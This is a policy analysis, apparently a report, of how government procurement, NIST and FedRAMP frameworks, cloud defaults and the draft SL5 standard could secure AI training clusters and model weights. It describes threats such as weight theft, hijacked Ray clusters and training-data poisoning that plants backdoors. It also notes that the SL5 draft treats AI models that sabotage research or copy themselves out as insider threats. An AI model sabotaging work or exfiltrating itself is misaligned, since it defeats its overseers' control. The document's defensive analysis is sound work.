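# Government procurement and cloud defaults as ways to secure AI training infrastructure

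## Training infrastructure, its weak points and three policy levers

Training infrastructure is the chips, storage, networks, software and accounts that organisations use to train and fine-tune AI models. Training produces model weights, the model's learned numbers, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The infrastructure also holds training data and source code, and provides a large amount of expensive computing power. A government that wants to make this infrastructure harder to break into can pass a general security law. It can also use three narrower levers: published compliance frameworks, conditions in its own contracts, and the default settings of cloud services. Their effect depends on what a training cluster consists of and who runs it.

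### One training run, from data store to finished weights

A large training cluster is a kind of high-performance computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes such machines as fundamental infrastructure for large-scale AI training (reported in Livesay 2025, *NIST draft recommends cybersecurity controls for 'high-performance computing systems'*). NIST divides them into four zones: an access zone where users log in, a management zone for administrators, a computing zone and a data storage zone (Guo 2024, *NIST HPC Security Working Group*, slides).

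*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed account, by the makers of the open Swiss language model Apertus, of how a training run passes through a supercomputer. The run took roughly three months and more than six million GPU-hours on Alps, a Swiss public machine. GPUs, also called accelerators, are the chips that do the training. The team released Apertus in September 2025 and gave its weights away, so a thief would have gained nothing by taking them, but a closed model passes through the same kinds of equipment.

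A training run starts at the data store, which for Apertus held about 63 terabytes of prepared text in some 2,800 files. An attacker may gain little from reading this data. The research organisation RAND left training data out of its analysis in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), partly because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from aggregators, and so never had sole control of it. Write access is more dangerous. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a paper on recording what goes into a model, lists malformed data, altered training parameters and injected code as ways to corrupt a run. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also counts inputs among the assets to protect, because an attacker could use them to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates.

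The next component is the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. Alps uses one called Slurm. Anyone who can submit jobs can use the chips and any files open to the job's account. Attackers have repeatedly exploited this kind of access in Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work over many computers. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, describes a campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 against education, biopharma and other sectors. Intruders used the computing power of exposed Ray servers and gained access to sensitive data. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025) describes a second campaign that ran cryptocurrency miners on hijacked clusters, some with chips that rent for three to four dollars an hour each. It also reports more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, but that count includes decoys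 set up for attackers, and a reachable server is not necessarily compromised. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for a company that sells protection against such attacks.

The scheduler starts the training software. Coles and colleagues list nine layers of it between the model's own code and the file system. Users of Alps brought their own software packages, mostly built on images from the chipmaker NVIDIA. A tampered component in any layer would run with the job's permissions. Old flaws also persist. A bug in the Linux kernel, reported and fixed in 2022, was still present in the newest version the centre had validated for Alps when Apertus was training. The bug crashed machines, and nobody reported an attack through it, but a security flaw could go unpatched in the same way.

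An intruder who gains control of the accelerators (up to 4,096 for Apertus) could use their computing time and copy the weights loaded on them. Encrypting weights on disk does not protect them while they are in use, because the chips need them decrypted. Confidential computing addresses this gap by using hardware to shield data while a processor works on it. RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was promising but not yet ready for production.

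During the run, the cluster regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which work can resume after a failure. Apertus saved one every 250 iterations. Checkpoints are necessary because failures are frequent. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites 419 interruptions in 54 days on a separate cluster of 16,000 GPUs, about one every three hours. To speed up recovery, engineers store the saved state in several places. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that keeps recent changes in the memory of the machine and its neighbours and sends full base copies to remote storage. A checkpoint from late in the run is nearly as useful to an attacker as the final model, and the least protected copy is the best target.

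The finished weights end up in a weight store, and often elsewhere too. Lisa Thiergart, first author of the draft standard above, says in the FAR.AI talk *Security* that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops. Besides the weights, a thief needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, according to RAND. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast this with stolen know-how, such as a better training method. Know-how can improve many later models, but only for someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Better cluster security protects only part of it, because it also exists in documents, conversations and people's heads.

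Theft of computing power is well documented, unlike theft of model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. However, RAND, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly. The absence of confirmed thefts is weak reassurance, since national security experts told RAND that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public.

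### Two populations and a divided responsibility

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use purpose-built clusters. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes one three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, and the largest runs in the field use tens of thousands. These clusters are fairly uniform, which makes them easier to defend. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model serves users, argues that operators control training clusters more tightly than the rented and scattered machines that run finished models. If so, a policy that secures only training clusters would not protect the more exposed copies of the weights.

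The second population is much larger and consists of firms, universities and public agencies that train small models or fine-tune existing ones, mostly on rented cloud services. They have fewer security staff, and their models are usually less valuable to a foreign state. The attacks on Ray servers show the kind of threat they face. Some organisations fit neither description. Alps, for example, is a very large machine, but it serves climate scientists and other researchers as well as AI teams, and Coles and colleagues contrast it with commercial operators' single-purpose clusters.

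Customers who rent computing from a cloud company share the security work with it, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. The provider typically secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates one customer from another. The customer secures its accounts, permissions, data and code, and configures the services it rents. A customer who rents bare machines has more to secure than one who uses a managed training service. AWS HPC Blog's *Building a secure and compliant HPC environment on AWS* (2024) applies shared responsibility to NIST's four zones and lists security tools for each, including network isolation for the access zone and activity logging for the management zone. These tools protect a cluster only if they are set up correctly.

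Ray shows how responsibility for security can fall between the software's maintainers, the cloud provider and the customer. Ray's maintainers say users must enforce security and isolation outside the cluster, and they dispute that the behaviour behind the attacks is a flaw. Many users put Ray on the open internet anyway. The software worked as designed, and a cloud provider could say the same of the machines it ran on, so the customer carried the risk, quite possibly without knowing it.

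### RAND's security levels

Most discussions of how much protection model weights need use the scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and collected 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts then estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the matching class. The resource figures below are upper bounds, as reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

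| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Approval by several people for sensitive access, insider-threat programme |
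| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND's scale also includes existing US government schemes. SL3 includes the controls in NIST's publication 800-171 and, in future, the top level of CMMC, the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' security. SL4 includes the "High" standard of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. Each scheme is only one of many requirements at its level, so a certificate alone would not bring a cluster to that level.

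The scale has limits as a basis for policy. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but much less on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The scale also covers only the theft of weights. RAND left out integrity and availability, so a cluster could score well and still train on poisoned data.

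### Whether developers spend too little

The usual argument for government involvement is that developers will buy less security than society needs. Nevo gives two reasons in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. First, a company bears only part of the harm when someone compromises its system. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Second, companies compete hard, so one that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not.

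An example with invented figures illustrates the first reason. Suppose a measure cuts the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points, and a theft would cost the developer $500 million and everyone else $2 billion. The measure is worth $10 million a year to the developer (2 per cent of $500 million) and $50 million a year to society as a whole (2 per cent of $2.5 billion). If it costs $30 million a year, a developer that considers only its own losses will not adopt it.

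Developers have strong reasons of their own to protect their weights, as Nevo concedes. No company wants a competitor to get such an expensive asset for free. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

When the attackers are criminals or industrial spies, the developer's interest in security largely matches the public's, and many SL1 and SL2 measures are ordinary good practice. The two interests diverge when the attacker is a state. After a theft, the developer still has its own copy of the model and can go on selling it, while the public bears the consequences of whatever the thief does with the stolen copy. Protecting against states is also more expensive and slows down research. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) therefore call for public money for protections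 that single companies cannot justify commercially. Several of them work for a firm that sells security services to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations.

There is little evidence about what companies do to secure their models. Nevo notes that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers commit to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Such commitments are weak evidence of how much a company spends on security, and a company may do more than it promises.

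The second population requires a different argument. A model stolen from a university laboratory will rarely endanger the public, but a hijacked cluster can, because the intruder may use it against others. Lumelsky and Elbaz warn that the network of captured Ray clusters could flood other sites with traffic. Poor security in this group looks more like the result of too little staff and attention than of a calculation about who bears the loss.

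### Three levers and the chain each must complete

A compliance framework is a published set of security requirements and a way to show that an organisation meets them. Each requirement, such as having two people approve any access to a model's weights, is called a control. A framework applies to an organisation only if a customer or regulator requires it or the organisation chooses to adopt it.

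A government that buys AI services can make such requirements a condition of the contract. It can then refuse suppliers who do not meet them, and can require a supplier to impose the same terms on its subcontractors, a practice procurement lawyers call flow-down.

A default is the setting a service has until the customer changes it. For example, a cloud provider might keep checkpoint storage closed to the internet unless the customer opens it. If the customer cannot open it, the setting is enforced.

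The three often work together, since a contract usually points to a framework and could also ask a cloud provider for particular defaults. Contracts suit frontier developers, who are few and may want government business. Defaults suit the many smaller users with whom no agency will ever negotiate. Whichever lever a government pulls, five things have to happen before training clusters become safer:

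1. Somebody has written an adequate requirement. A framework designed for office computers may have nothing on job schedulers or checkpoints.
2. The requirement applies to the training systems. An agency that buys access to a finished model may be buying a service that runs on entirely different machines from those that trained it.
3. The supplier accepts it. A developer can turn down the contract, and a cloud provider can decline to change a default that its customers like.
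4. Somebody really implements it. A supplier can sign a statement that is untrue, and a customer can switch a default off.
5. Attackers then succeed less often. A cluster may meet every requirement and still fall to an attack that nobody thought to cover.

If each link had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would have about a one in three chance of holding. The following sections examine each link in turn. Most of the evidence on the last two links comes from ordinary corporate and government IT, where the attackers are usually weaker than the states at the top of RAND's scale and the systems are much better understood than AI training infrastructure.

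## What security standards ask of a training cluster

Most US government requirements for computer security come from one catalogue, NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-53. It has more than a thousand entries in 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as access control (AC) or personnel security (PS). An entry is either a control or an enhancement, which makes a control stricter or more specific. For example, the control AC-3 requires a system to enforce its access rules, and the enhancement AC-3(2) also requires two authorised people to approve certain actions.

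Many entries contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. AC-3(2), for example, lets the organisation choose which actions need two approvals. An AI developer could include copying model weights, but could also leave it out and still comply.

A companion document, SP 800-53B, defines three baselines drawn from the catalogue. An agency chooses one by estimating how much damage would follow if somebody read, altered or disabled the system. Limited damage leads to the low baseline of 149 entries, serious damage to the moderate baseline of 287, and severe or catastrophic damage to the high baseline of 370. FedRAMP builds its own levels on these baselines.

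The agency then tailors the baseline to its system. If many organisations run the same unusual kind of system, experts can do the tailoring once and publish it as an overlay. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance. An overlay can add controls from outside the baseline, set values that controls leave open, and explain how a control should work on a particular kind of machine. The catalogue's current revision dates from 2020 and covers computers in general, so anything specific to training clusters has to come from an overlay.

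### SP 800-171, ISO 27001 and SOC 2

Private companies more often deal with three other schemes, which differ in what they cover and in what they prove.

SP 800-171 protects controlled unclassified information (sensitive government information that is not secret) on contractors' own systems. NIST derived it from the moderate baseline, keeping mainly the controls that protect confidentiality. The 2024 revision has 97 requirements. They apply to a training cluster only if it holds such information, and a company's own model weights usually do not qualify. SP 800-171 only lists requirements, so a separate check such as CMMC is needed to verify that a contractor meets them. For information that advanced attackers are likely to pursue, NIST (2026) released a revised set of enhanced requirements, SP 800-172, in May.

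ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company must identify its risks, choose controls to address them and review the results. An annex lists 93 controls, and the company can leave out any of them if it justifies doing so. It also decides which offices, products or systems the certificate covers. The certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working management process within that scope, but it is weak evidence that the controls would stop a capable attacker.

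SOC 2 is a report by an independent accounting firm. A company describes a system and its controls, and the accountants assess them against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, which makes it better evidence of daily practice. But a developer could obtain a Type 2 report for the service it sells and leave the training cluster out of the description.

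None of the three standards has requirements written for model weights, checkpoints or job schedulers, so a buyer should check each standard's scope before relying on it.

### NIST's documents on AI and supercomputers

NIST has five publications or projects that come closer to the subject. Only two of them are finished.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A, secure development practices for AI models | Final, July 2024 | Training and fine-tuning; running the finished system is out of scope |
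| SP 800-234, overlay for high-performance computing | Final, May 2026 | The machines that train models, along with other supercomputers |
| Control overlays for AI systems | Concept paper and one outline | Mostly deployment; one use case for developers |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Security goals for AI in general |
| SP 800-239, analysis of AI data centres | Draft, July 2026 | Threats and gaps in both training and deployment |

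SP 800-218A adapts NIST's general advice on writing secure software for AI development. It recommends that developers check training data before using it and protect weights from unauthorised access and changes, among other practices. Developers can follow these recommendations in many ways.

The control overlays should eventually turn such advice into controls that an assessor can check. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases. (NIST replaced "AI" in the project's title in October 2026 because an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead.) Two use cases cover AI agents, which is a deployment matter. Two more cover organisations that use generative or predictive models and may adapt them, so they touch on fine-tuning. The fifth, for developers, would map the SP 800-53 controls to the model files and practices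 in SP 800-218A and to separate draft guidance on misuse, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*. That mapping would be the most useful part for training clusters, but the only outline so far, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), deals with using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as software that screens loan applications.

The Cyber AI Profile is more general still. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes that organisations should aim for, and an outcome such as "data at rest is protected" does not specify how to store a checkpoint. The profile may still influence contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, expects the Pentagon to consider it when writing security rules for the AI it buys.

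SP 800-234 is the closest to a finished standard for the machines themselves. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), who include supercomputer operators from national laboratories, NASA and universities, start from the moderate baseline and adapt 60 of its controls. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, their 2025 draft, explains the adaptations zone by zone. Everyone needs multifactor login to enter the system. Only administrators can log in to the management and storage zones, and users can reach only the computing nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. Operators should clear an accelerator's memory before the next user gets it. On a shared or rented cluster, one customer's weights might otherwise remain on the chip when it passes to another customer.

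Other adaptations relax a control because it would slow the machine down or interrupt work:

- Encrypting traffic inside the cluster "may not be practical at this time", so operators may rely on private networks instead.
- A list of permitted software may be impractical where users write and install their own.
- Integrity checks apply to system software and leave out what users install.
- The computing and storage zones get the lowest priority for logging.
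- Security patches may have to wait for long jobs to finish.

These choices are reasonable for a university machine with hundreds of users and little worth stealing, but they suit a frontier developer poorly. During a training run, weights and checkpoints sit in the computing and storage zones, where the draft allows the least detailed logs. Users install much of the training code themselves, as they did for Apertus, so the integrity checks would miss it. Guo and colleagues say that operators can customise the overlay further, and that a machine serving several separate customers may need its own overlay.

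NIST has begun to examine how AI clusters differ from supercomputers. Its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares their hardware, software, workflows and storage, identifies threats and outlines possible solutions. The comment period ended on 25 September. A law-firm alert, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), links the draft to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Agencies can make compliance with a baseline a contract term, but they could not yet do so with this draft, which consists of analysis and basic recommendations.

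### The SL5 draft: networks, buildings and people

The most demanding proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security engineers from frontier developers, data-centre companies and government. It aims to let a developer reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale, within six months of deciding to do so, by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 of its standard, published in March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The acknowledgements name security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Thiergart and colleagues note that this does not imply endorsement.

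The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53. It protects "covered models", those that a developer considers dangerous or valuable enough to need SL5. Under the draft, developers build, train and internally use these models on an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to the outside. The network can span several sites, with each link between them passing through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

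This network contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated areas for every system that handles the weights directly. Developers train, fine-tune and run covered models there. Each enclave occupies a single facility. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in it, and engineers may not write code interactively. This is a large change from current practice, where researchers edit and rerun code throughout the day. Experiments that do not need the weights run outside the enclave in confined environments. The air gap also rules out selling access to a covered model over the internet from the same network. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer that gets value from its best models by using them for internal AI research.

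The facility rules are partly based on ICD 705, the US standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete enclosure, normally without windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors and cannot bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Shielding blocks electromagnetic signals that could reveal what the machines are doing. The developer's own chief security officer or a site security manager certifies the building, whereas a government body would certify a classified one.

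Staff fall into five tiers, from those with ordinary office access to custodians of the weights. All staff complete a private version of the US government's security clearance form. The developer screens them again every 13 to 18 months, more often in the higher tiers. Only top-tier staff may enter the secure area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Operations on the weights need two approvals, at least one from a top-tier custodian.

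The developer must also hold all outside data in a separate staging area until software has screened it for poisoned training examples and similar attacks. People review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that present detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so stopping them this way will require detectors that have not yet been built.

They also acknowledge other gaps. A company cannot search government intelligence files, so private vetting may never catch a well-prepared spy. Laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely an employer can monitor staff. It is uncertain whether any long-distance link, even one with two encryption devices, can withstand an attack by a leading state. They also ask whether a company's certification of its own building offers meaningful assurance. The answers to these questions could change the requirements,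 and some may depend on government help that developers cannot buy.

### How much an outbound limit slows a thief

The draft's most distinctive control is a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Model weights are large and most useful outputs are small, so a slow connection can carry the outputs, but stealing the weights through it would take a very long time. Hardware enforces the limit, so an intruder who takes over the software cannot raise it.

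The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up roughly 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A thief who used only a tenth of the slower connection to avoid notice would need about two and a half years.

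These times depend on the size of the file. Many models still work well at a quarter of their original precision, and a thief who compressed the weights that far would need only 23 days. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would take about 13 days without compression. RAND's top class of attacker can spend several years on an operation, so a limit of 1 megabit per second would not stop it on its own. The limit gives defenders time to notice the theft, and it makes the model older by the time the thief has all of it. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact speed to be set according to the size of the model and the expected attacker.

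Several kinds of harm need very little outbound data. A 10-megabyte document describing a new training method would take 80 seconds to send out. An intruder could poison the training data, sabotage a run, or collect the model's answers and use them to train an imitation. The limit applies only to the network, so somebody could still carry the weights out on a disk. The draft relies on the building rules, two-person approvals and staff vetting to prevent that.

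The limit also restricts honest users. A token, the unit of text a language model produces, takes about four bytes, so 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second. If each copy of a model writes 50 tokens per second, the link can carry the output of about 600 copies at once. A developer running many thousands of automated researchers would need to process most of their output inside the enclave. One suggestion in the draft is to remove the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves.

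The draft would hinder training across several sites the most. Machines that train one model together normally exchange updates at every step, often every few seconds. The draft bars direct connections between enclaves at different sites and requires any transfer too large for the outbound limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest that some kinds of training could rely on daily exchanges by physical delivery, but concede that distributed training may prove infeasible.

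A faster link would not resolve this conflict. To exchange 1 terabyte of updates once a day, two sites need about 93 megabits per second, and at that speed a thief could copy a 1-terabyte model in a day. Better compression of the updates would help, but any link that can carry updates as large as the model can also carry the model itself. The developer has to choose between this protection and spreading a run over several sites, which the largest runs would require if no single site had enough electricity for them.

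### What the accelerators would have to do

The SL5 draft requires confidential computing to protect weights in use. In an ordinary server, the main processor (the host) can read the accelerator's memory, so whoever controls the host can take the weights. Under the draft, the accelerator must be able to block that access. Data would reach the chip encrypted, and the chip would decrypt it internally and encrypt the results before the host could see them. The draft also requires encryption for connections between chips.

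Each accelerator must also hold a secret key from the factory and use it to prove its identity and which software it booted, a process called attestation. The accelerator must reject unsigned code and resist physical tampering.

Commercial chips do not yet meet this specification. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reported that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs, which ruled out any serious training run. The SL5 draft, a year later, identifies different problems. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on a protected area of the host's processor, and manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into a program that leaks data. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, addresses this by having the accelerator's firmware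 check the order of operations, but Thiergart and colleagues list whether such checks are feasible for training as an open question.

Gekker and colleagues asked 14 specialists from industry, government and civil society to score possible work on AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance but did not reach the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Writing AI security standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. With so few respondents, the exact ranks mean little, but the contrast is plausible. Writing a standard costs far less than redesigning a chip, but the standard protects nothing until someone implements it.

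### The high baseline beside the SL5 draft

An agency that wanted a requirement today could specify the high baseline. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from that baseline until an AI-specific standard exists and documenting where accelerator networks need something different. The table compares the baseline with the SL5 draft.

| Control | In the high baseline? | What the SL5 draft specifies |
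|---|---|---|
| Boundary protection, SC-7 | Yes | No connection to outside networks |
| Isolation of components, SC-7(21) | Yes | Weight enclaves, each within one facility |
| Prevention of exfiltration, SC-7(10) | No | Hardware limit on outbound data |
| Dual authorisation, AC-3(2) | No | Two approvals for operations on weights |
| Permitted software only, CM-7(5) | Yes | Tested and signed code; no interactive coding |
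| Encryption in transit, SC-8(1) | Yes | Extends to connections between chips |
| Device authentication, IA-3 | Yes | Accelerators verify each other before exchanging data |
| Hardware-enforced separation, SC-49 | No | Accelerator can block its host |
| Malicious code protection, SI-3 | Yes | Treats poisoned data and jailbreak attempts as malicious code |
| Personnel screening, PS-3 | Yes | Detailed disclosure form; repeat screening on a fixed schedule |
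| Emissions security, PE-19(1) | No | Shielded rooms, and shielded racks for weight enclaves |

Of the 43 entries in the SL5 draft, 21 are in the high baseline and 15 are in the moderate baseline that SP 800-234 uses. These counts overstate the overlap, because much of the difference between the documents is in how they fill in the blanks within entries. For example, an operator could meet the high baseline's device authentication requirement by checking laptops and servers without considering accelerators.

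The controls missing from the high baseline matter most for theft by insiders and states. A cluster could meet every control in the baseline and still let one authorised administrator, acting alone, copy the weights. It could also have no limit on the speed of its outbound connection. The Foundation for American Innovation found that data-centre standards in general rarely recommend enough protection against information leaking through equipment emissions outside classified settings.

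The high baseline is broader in other respects, covering incident response, contingency planning, maintenance and staff training, which version 0.1 of the SL5 draft omits. A developer that adopted only the current draft would have strong protection against a break-in but would not be required to rehearse its response to one. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete standard on the Pentagon's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information, which already include FedRAMP High.

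SP 800-234 and the SL5 draft also conflict, because they were written for different kinds of systems. The 2025 version of SP 800-234, the supercomputer overlay, allows unencrypted internal traffic and user-installed software, while the SL5 draft prohibits both inside an enclave. A contract that applied SP 800-234 to a frontier developer would therefore permit some of the weaknesses the SL5 draft is meant to remove. A contract that imposed the SL5 draft on a university would probably end its research.

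### Whether written standards arrive too late

A common objection to relying on standards is that committees work more slowly than attackers and AI engineers, and NIST's overlays support this objection. In 2025 NIST planned to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. A year later the project page still offered only the concept paper and the outline. NIST's *News & Updates* lists 25 items from late June to late October 2026, including a draft on storage security and the analysis of AI data centres, but no AI overlay. SP 800-234 moved faster but still took a year to go from draft to final text.

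A standard can fall behind practice in that time. The supercomputer overlay said in May 2025 that internal encryption might be impractical. A month earlier, Petrie and colleagues had reported that Amazon was working on network cards to encrypt all traffic between its servers. The SL5 draft identifies AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat, but defers specific defences to a later version.

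NIST can update its security controls quickly when it changes only a few. In October 2023 it opened a two-week comment period on new controls, and it published the update on 7 November, three weeks after the proposal. In August 2025 it issued another release, on software updates and patches, less than three months after the executive order that prompted it (NIST, 2025).

The catalogue also goes out of date slowly because its entries are general. Dual authorisation, exfiltration limits and hardware-enforced separation were all in the 2020 revision, before anyone wrote about weight enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues wrote nearly all of their draft using existing controls, and went outside the catalogue mainly for the building rules. The delay therefore comes more from selecting controls for training clusters and filling in the details they leave open than from naming the right protections.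 That work needs people who know both security and large-scale training. Gekker and colleagues call for training-phase specifications that barely slow the run and set measurable limits on delay, and for concrete requirements at each of RAND's upper levels. They also want standards bodies to have access to intelligence about real attacks.

The delay matters less for smaller organisations, because they mostly face old techniques. The attackers who hijacked Ray clusters, for example, found servers open to the internet. Even the low baseline requires control over outside connections, so those victims did not need a newer standard.

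Hardware is the slowest step for frontier developers. The SL5 draft calls for developers to give chipmakers their security requirements during the design phase, because no one can add features such as device-controlled memory isolation once the design has gone to manufacturing. A developer that waits for a final standard before talking to its supplier will be buying chips designed without those requirements.

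## Whether buying an AI service reaches the systems that trained it

When an agency buys access to a finished model, the security conditions protect the training cluster only if the rules define the service broadly enough to include it. US civilian agencies rely mainly on FedRAMP, which applies to cloud services of all kinds, and on a contract clause about language models that took effect in October 2026.

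### How a service gets through FedRAMP

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies could share one security assessment of a cloud service instead of each doing its own. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs the programme.

In May FedRAMP (2026) replaced the term "authorisation" with "certification", and its low, moderate and high impact levels with Classes A to D. New consolidated rules followed on 24 June. Class B roughly matches the old low level, Class C moderate and Class D high, while Class A offers only minimal assurance. Moderate was the usual choice under the old system, accounting for 76 per cent of the authorisations that major agencies were using in April 2023, according to *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

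Under the current rules and definitions, which FedRAMP (2026) published together, certification works as follows:

1. The provider chooses a class and identifies the systems that make up its service. The line around them is the authorisation boundary, and FedRAMP now calls the systems inside it the minimum assessment scope.
2. The provider puts the required protections in place and gathers evidence that they work.
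3. An independent assessor, hired by the provider from firms that FedRAMP recognises, tests the protections and reports the results.
4. FedRAMP reviews the evidence and decides whether to certify the service. On an older route, an agency sponsors the service and reviews it first.
5. Each agency that wants the service uses the same evidence to make its own decision.
6. The provider reports incidents and significant changes, and an assessor typically repeats the assessment every year.

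Providers can supply two kinds of evidence. The older kind, Rev5, consists mostly of written plans in which the provider describes how it meets each control in a baseline drawn from NIST's SP 800-53. The assessor checks these descriptions against the system. FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, relies on Key Security Indicators. Each indicator is a result the provider should achieve, and the provider writes software to measure it wherever possible. For example, a Rev5 plan might describe the company's policy on multifactor login, while a 20x check could query every account each day and list any without it. FedRAMP does not accept the output of generative AI as a factual record of a system's state.

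FedRAMP tested the new method at the Moderate level from November 2025 to March 2026. It received 14 qualifying submissions and judged that the indicators adapted easily to higher security levels, although assessors were unsure how deeply to test (FedRAMP, 2026). The first full Class C certification under 20x came in November.

Certification has been expensive. Eight of the 13 providers that GAO selected for its 2024 report estimated that it cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million. The providers counted different things. One estimate of about $367,000 covered only the assessor, while another of $3 million also included staff, contractors and new infrastructure. Agencies estimated that sponsoring a service cost them between $12,000 and $706,000. The sample was small and predates 20x, which could lower these costs through automation.

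Delays were also common. One provider told GAO it had asked for updates on its review for several months without an answer. In GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), officials at 15 of 24 major agencies reported trouble finding authorised services. Eleven of those agencies had abandoned or significantly delayed purchases because a vendor was unable or unwilling to go through FedRAMP. The housing department had to restart one purchase after the vendor gave up its authorisation because maintaining it cost too much.

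These costs give providers a reason to keep the assessed system small. Four providers told GAO that they had to duplicate some security functions, such as vulnerability management, in a separate government version of their service. An AI developer that builds such a version further separates the systems FedRAMP assesses from the cluster that trains its models.

### What the scope rule includes

The same scope rule applies to Rev5 and 20x. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include "all information resources that are likely to handle federal customer data" and any that are "likely to impact the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of the data the service handles.

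The definitions of these terms matter:

- **Federal customer data** means whatever an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service. It excludes account information, usage statistics and similar records that the provider generates.
- **Handling** includes any possible action taken with information, from viewing it to deleting it.
- **An information resource** can be a machine, a piece of code, a policy or an employee.
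- **Likely** means having a reasonable degree of probability in the context.

The rule does not mention training clusters, so whether it covers one depends on how the supplier trains and runs its models.

### A chatbot whose model came from another cluster

Suppose a developer trains a model on one cluster, then copies the weights to a second cluster, where it runs a chatbot for federal agencies. The training cluster never receives the agencies' prompts or files, so it does not handle federal customer data. FedRAMP covers the training cluster only if it is likely to affect that data.

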